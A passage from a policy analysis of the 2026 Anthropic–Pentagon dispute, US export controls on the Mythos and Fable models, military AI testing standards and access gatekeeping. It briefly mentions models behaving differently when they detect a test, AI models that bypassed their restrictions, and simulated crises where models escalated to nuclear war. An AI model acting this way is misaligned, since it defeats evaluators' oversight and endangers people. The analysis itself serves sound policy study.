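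Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos could find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and this ability reportedly led to the directive. This is the clearest case of officials restricting a product because of a danger its maker had described. But the officials may not have relied on the announcement alone, since several agencies had received briefings on the model by then and the NSA was reportedly using it.

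The controls ended around 1 July, and in August Anthropic was updating Fable 5 for general users. The controls must have cost the company sales while the models were unavailable, but it kept growing, and its revenue in the third quarter was higher than in the whole first half of the year.

Restrictions may hurt a developer's business more abroad than at home. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that any country without its own frontier developer should now assume that Washington can withdraw its access to American models within days. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees and keep downloadable models, many of the best of which are Chinese, in reserve. A foreign ministry that follows this advice will buy less from Anthropic, even if it believes that Mythos is as capable as the company says.

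Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies make some of their announcements about dangerous models to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt, because they need enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic's April announcement may have been partly meant to impress customers, but it helped persuade the government to take the product away from those customers.

### Accepting the danger, rejecting the companies

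*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that developers should have expected governments to restrict or coerce them. For years they compared AI to nuclear weapons and called for controls to stop it spreading. They expected governments to entrust it to a few responsible companies, which would also have protected those companies from competitors. But if AI is as powerful as a nuclear weapon, an elected government has a stronger claim to control it than a private company does, so officials could accept that AI was dangerous and still refuse to leave it in the companies' hands.

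The developers' position does have a weakness here. Anyone who says a technology could decide the fate of nations will struggle to explain why a start-up's board should decide how to use it. Anthropic can answer that it claimed only the right to refuse two uses of its own product, not the power to stop the government from pursuing them, and that it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

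The argument explains the export controls much better than the Pentagon dispute. When the Commerce Department restricted Mythos and Fable, it treated them as weapons that Anthropic shouldn't be free to distribute. Hegseth, however, was enforcing a rule about contracts that he could also have applied to a company selling trucks to the Pentagon. When Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment, both accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the military, and neither said that Claude was too powerful for a private company to control.

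The institute also thinks the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over who would set the terms in future, not over anything the military was doing at the time. It thinks the Pentagon was then using AI mostly to write, analyse and simulate. The institute expected Anthropic to settle, but the company sued.

### A threat and indispensable

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, criticizes the Pentagon's two threats against Anthropic. The supply-chain label would have implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, and using the Defense Production Act that the military couldn't do without it. Piper infers that neither was true and that the Pentagon wanted to punish Anthropic. She adds that the government hadn't put the label on Chinese AI models, including one that sends data to servers in China.

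A supplier can be both indispensable and a threat. If an army buys all its ammunition from one factory, and the owner reserves the right to stop deliveries during a war, the army's dependence makes the owner a risk. Hegseth may have seen Anthropic this way, since Claude was then the only leading model on the military's classified networks.

Piper's objection is much stronger against the claim that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its model. No sensible official would force a suspected saboteur to build more software for the army. Lin drew the same conclusion from the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the government's later interest in Mythos. The Washington majority avoided the contradiction by setting bad motives aside, reasoning that Anthropic was a risk because it might openly withhold something the Pentagon wanted. That reading is coherent, but it makes the label a judgement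 about the supplier's willingness to obey, which has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

An AI policy expert told Piper that the Pentagon might have reacted just as badly if Anthropic had forbidden it to "nuke the moon". The expert meant that officials objected to a supplier setting any terms. Hegseth's instruction to put the same clause into every AI contract supports that interpretation.

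Claude was also easier to replace than the threats implied. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and by September the Pentagon had nearly finished moving its classified work to them. Officials clearly valued advanced AI, but several companies could provide it.

### Poor advertising, or advertising that worked

These events could mean that warnings are bad for business. Anthropic, the developer best known for them, lost its military work and had to switch off its best models, while less outspoken companies took over its contracts. The events could also mean that officials believed what Anthropic had been telling them, since governments don't usually put export controls on software they consider ordinary.

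The Pentagon dispute is weak evidence for either view. Anthropic lost that business because it refused the terms, so the loss doesn't show that warnings deterred the Pentagon. The Pentagon also didn't need warnings to learn that Claude was useful, because it had been using the model for two years. The Internet Governance Project thinks the military was drawn to features that Anthropic developed in the name of safety and privacy, such as reliable analysis and the ability to run on a customer's own servers.

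The export controls are better evidence that officials believed Anthropic, but the effect of the company's warnings is hard to separate from the effect of the model's performance. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind Mythos on security benchmarks, yet Woodward and Rogoyski describe no similar directive to OpenAI. Officials may have singled out Anthropic because it had publicized the danger so heavily, because Mythos was the stronger model, or because they already distrusted the company.

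A company can lose money when officials believe its warning. Suppose officials who accept a warning are equally likely to respond with contracts worth $1 billion or with restrictions that cost the company $2 billion. The company then loses an average of $500 million each time it convinces them. The critics' argument about incentives therefore depends on whether executives expected to gain from being believed. They could reasonably have expected to in 2025, when the Pentagon was awarding contracts and nobody had restricted a model, but they had much less reason to by July 2026.

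If developers had been warning mainly to win favour with the US government, they would probably have become quieter after June. Instead, Amodei and Altman gave some of their gravest warnings in September. This counts against the idea that Washington was their main audience, but it doesn't rule out other motives. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Scientific American, and some of them may trust a company more for having stood up to the Pentagon. The Takshashila Institution suggests that Anthropic refused partly to act consistently with its brand. The summer's break-ins may also simply have frightened the executives.

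Trump is a difficult case for both readings. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax in September, yet his administration had bought models from every leading American developer, arranged to test new ones in secret and restricted the export of two. He evidently wanted control over AI without fearing extinction. But his June order treats AI cyberattacks as a real danger, so he did accept one kind of warning, the kind that most resembles a description of a weapon.

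## Effects on safety standards and public oversight

Once officials accept that AI could cause a catastrophe, someone has to decide how much risk to tolerate and how to test for it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over both decisions, and that this will make military systems less safe. They could be right even if every warning was sincere.

### Who decides what is safe enough

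Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later worked on commercial nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail and how many people will die, but how many deaths are tolerable in return for electricity depends on what people value. In a democracy, therefore, elected representatives and regulators, not engineers, set the risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act before a system may be used. Starr thought it was a sign of an autocratic society when experts made that decision themselves.

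For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people accept in daily life, and a far stricter target for designers. So he also went beyond measurement, but legislators could debate his number and reject it.

AI developers mostly write their own thresholds. Anthropic, for example, wrote and has since reworded its threshold for help with new biological weapons, and it tests its own models against that threshold. Developers can fairly reply that their own thresholds are better than none, and Khlaaf and Myers West also blame governments for failing to agree on any. The June executive order gave the NSA the decision on one threshold, but that threshold is classified, so the public still can't debate it.

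Khlaaf and Myers West also object to developers' emphasis on societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people at once. Individual risk is one person's chance of dying in a year. Starr thought democracies considered both, whereas autocracies and armed forces gave too much weight to societal risk because they wanted to preserve the regime. Khlaaf and Myers West think American AI policy is moving towards the autocratic approach.

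This part of the argument is less convincing. Suppose an AI system had a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Each person's annual risk would be the same, which would just meet Starr's upper limit, although the chance of extinction within a century would be about 1%. A democratic public would surely want a separate limit for such events. Letting a company or a secret committee choose that limit may be autocratic, but worrying about catastrophe isn't autocratic in itself.

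### Promises and numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what the words mean. In computer security, for example, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation can detect and stop it, but AI developers use the word for trying to make a model produce harmful answers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set a target, whereas engineers set the target first and use the safety case to show that they have met it. An officer who knows only the original meanings of these terms might approve a system without realising that it hasn't passed the tests they used to refer to.

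Safety integrity levels show what a target looks like in established engineering. They rate protective equipment, such as an automatic shutdown system, by how often it fails when someone needs it. Khlaaf and Myers West give these values:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which the equipment reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
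| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose a boiler overheats once a year, and a regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The shutdown system must fail no more than once in every 5,000 overheatings, or 0.02% of the time, which requires level 3. If the system passed about 15,000 independent trials without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that it met the limit.

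Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the claim in AI developers' safety frameworks that a model will not autonomously try to cause "large-scale catastrophe". The frameworks don't define "catastrophe" or "autonomously" and give no maximum probability. Testers therefore can't work out how many trials would be enough, and after an accident people could argue about whether the developer had broken its promise.

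A developer could reasonably object to copying the table. Faults in a boiler's shutdown system are roughly random, but an attacker searches for a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A failure rate from ordinary trials would then be much too low. The developer should still define its terms. The survey of 272 experts defined catastrophic harm by numbers of deaths and financial losses, and a developer could do the same and say what probability it considers acceptable.

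Loose use of the word "safety" may also have made safety easier to dismiss. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They think Vance could present the two as conflicting because people in AI had come to use "safety" for speculative dangers. That is plausible, though he may simply have disliked regulation.

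### Finding flaws and choosing targets

Khlaaf and Myers West criticized manufactured metrics because general test scores are weak evidence of whether a system works in a particular military job. The same is true of a high score on a dangerous task, since a model that is good at finding software flaws isn't necessarily reliable enough to choose bombing targets.

A model that finds a flaw in a program in only 5% of its attempts is still a dangerous hacking tool, because each attempt costs little and the model can run the program to check its answer. Over 100 independent attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one flaw. If an army used a model with the same success rate to pick out enemy fighters from intercepted phone calls, 95 of every 100 people the model named would be the wrong people, and the army would have no quick test to show which ones.

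Real targeting software would have to be much better than that, but its errors can accumulate. If a system transcribes a call, translates it and identifies the speaker with 90% accuracy at each step, it gets all three right only about 73% of the time. Khlaaf and Myers West cite reports that Israeli forces used general-purpose AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza and to help identify targets, although such models are less accurate in Arabic. These reports support the worry about inadequate testing, but they don't show that anyone trusted the models because of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, not whether a system is safe in a particular use.

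Some companies exaggerate how ready their products are. Panter writes in *DoD's AI Balancing Act* that vendors have marketed language models as immediate replacements for human intelligence analysts, even though the models tend to make things up. But these are ordinary sales claims, not warnings. Anthropic said Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, but it told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It didn't make the inference that Khlaaf and Myers West criticize.

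Panter also thinks some critics exaggerate the danger of military AI. Several studies found that off-the-shelf models given imaginary international crises often escalated to nuclear war. In a follow-up study, Panter and a colleague found that simple instructions, such as to be cautious, significantly reduced escalation. The result is reassuring about those models, but it also supports Khlaaf and Myers West's view that testers should examine a system as people will use it.

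Capability evaluations instead measure what someone could do by misusing a model. Even an unreliable model can be dangerous in this way, because a hacker can fail 95 times and still get in. Testing a targeting system for its intended use wouldn't reveal whether the underlying model could help somebody make a virus, so a government needs both kinds of test. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that capability evaluations can be useful, but object to using them in place of tests for a defined purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* treats benchmarks as one tool within the Pentagon's testing process, which suggests that the two kinds of test can coexist.

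### Whether one kind of test has replaced the other

Khlaaf and Myers West's most direct example of replacement is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to decide how to evaluate generative AI for defence. They say the task force used capability evaluations instead of starting from established safety methods, and that its work led to a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also say the Pentagon has released few details of how that unit would test systems. The example shows that officials adopted this approach, but with so little public detail it is hard to know what other testing took place.

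There is better evidence that the Pentagon has weakened its testing in general. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff sharply in May 2025. The cuts reduced its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and the number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The letter draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending. The auditors warned that soldiers could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

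According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), Hegseth said some of the Pentagon testing office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. He didn't say that capability evaluations had made the office unnecessary. The office also oversees missiles, aircraft and many other systems unrelated to language models.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closer to what Khlaaf and Myers West feared. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to faster adoption. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough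 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Khlaaf and Myers West had described this arms-race reasoning nine months earlier, and the word "alignment" comes from AI laboratories. Developers who told the government that China might win the race may have encouraged this reasoning. Their warnings about biological weapons or loss of control seem less likely to have done so, because those dangers would normally be a reason to test more.

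Later policy was more cautious, at least on paper. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that still called for faster adoption but required testing for reliability as well as security. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the new caution partly to AI models that had bypassed their restrictions and to Mythos's ability to find flaws. If he is right, fear of what AI could do helped lead officials to require more reliability testing.

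In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the memorandum requires systems that work beyond expected conditions and that commanders can switch off when something goes wrong. It also calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out its promises. The audit gives another reason for doubt, since the Pentagon has far fewer people left to oversee weapons tests.

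The Pentagon has reduced independent testing and, according to its own documents, did so mainly to move faster. None of this evidence shows that officials dropped a reliability test because a model had done well on a capability evaluation.

### Who gets access

Officials who accept that a model is dangerous also have to decide who may use it. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel agrees that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies and that companies have good reasons to give vetted experts access first. But she objects that a small group increasingly settles questions of access "in the register of national security", on terms that nobody else can see. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

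Hurel uses "fragmentation" to mean that each company and government sets its own rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have separate schemes for cybersecurity researchers, some of whom don't know exactly what kind of access they have. In its code of practice, the European Union asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. Evaluators can't say much about whether a model is safe if they don't know what the company has withheld.

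Exclusion mainly affects people outside the United States. Hurel thinks the June export controls on Mythos and Fable gave other countries more reason to build or adopt alternatives. British firms, including the arms maker BAE Systems, had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a freely downloadable Chinese model.

Hurel is less worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator, than about the government gaining control of AI developers. Without shared standards, she argues, each developer negotiates with the US government alone, which makes it easier for the government to shape what the developer sells and to whom. But she also thinks developers may benefit, because early contact with security agencies can help them win contracts and keep competitors out.

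Hurel wants governments and companies to agree on what each level of access involves and to publish the criteria for granting it. She asks, for example, whether a government needs 30 days to review a model before release or whether negotiators simply settled on that period. The European Union's AI Act already gives regulators published powers to demand information and to evaluate models, including through independent experts. But she notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. They may be more open with an agency that can't punish them.

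### What needs to be secret

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If evaluators published a working attack on a browser before its maker fixed the flaw, criminals could use the attack. A detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could stay dangerous for much longer. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, which would make the results meaningless.

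State evaluators can examine evidence of dangerous capabilities without publishing it, and they don't profit when a model looks powerful. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos, it supported the company's main claim and described the limits of its own evidence, without publishing an attack that criminals could use.

An evaluator independent of the company may still have its own interest in the model. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it recommended holding back a model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it wanted to protect the public or keep the model for its own hacking operations. A classified threshold makes the motive harder to judge.

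An agency could publish which abilities it tests, what level of success leads to restrictions and who can appeal, without endangering anyone, while keeping the attacks used in its tests secret. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that agencies had 120 days from June to write standard testing methods for AI in national security, but would publish them only "where appropriate".

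Weapons testing provides a precedent. When the Pentagon's testing office submits a classified annual report, the law requires it to give Congress an unclassified version as well. Members of Congress say the law has been understood this way for more than 40 years, so the public has been able to read about faults in fighter jets and missiles. By the end of July 2026, however, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified annual reports from the testing office's website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. A legal duty to publish evidently does not guarantee that the department will comply, but it gave Congress grounds to complain.

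### Whether extinction crowds out other dangers

Sarah Shoker's complaint about the September warnings also concerns public oversight. She said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as killing with military AI. In the article ABC News published, she added that companies are more comfortable when the conversation is about unproven threats. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* had earlier named military misuse among the problems that fear of a rogue superintelligence could push aside.

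The best experiments on this question are in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others saw headlines about its current harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated different dangers.

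In the first and third studies, the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the claim that extinction warnings divert attention from those harms. The larger third study found no such effect.

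These experiments make it unlikely that people stop caring about one danger when they read about another. They provide less evidence about Shoker's claim, which concerns how politicians and journalists spend their time. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and they didn't ask about military harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the effects on funding and regulatory attention remain an open question.

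Evidence about institutions also gives little support to the idea that these warnings generally divert attention from other harms. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by US state AI committees with academic research on how people interact with computers. Nearly half of the academic papers discussed AI that conflicts with human goals or pursues its own. None of the committee reports did, but 44% discussed misinformation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage concentrated on tangible harms to society. However, state committees don't control the military, and the study of news coverage predates the warnings of September 2026.

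*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* divides the distraction argument into separate claims and finds most of them unsupported. For example, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, the opposite of what one would expect if the argument were correct. The paper accepts that some trade-offs are possible, since cleaning biased training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Its examples are about civilian policy.

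The most relevant case for military AI is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The developer best known for warning of catastrophe drew public attention to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and two courts then had to consider its position. This suggests that warnings don't always distract from military uses. But the dispute was about what the Pentagon might do with Claude, not about people already killed with the help of AI-assisted targeting. Shoker could still be right that warnings distract from those deaths. A researcher could test her claim by counting hearings and news reports on such deaths before and after the September warnings, while allowing for changes in the wars.

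Hurel makes a narrower claim that is easier to support. She worries that attention to frontier models may lead to neglect of basic security measures, such as proper authentication and protection against phishing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre later said that good practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026. If a government can fund only one, helping organisations install updates might therefore protect more of them than vetting the next frontier model would. The Centre's statement doesn't show, however, that officials neglected the basics because they were worried about Mythos.
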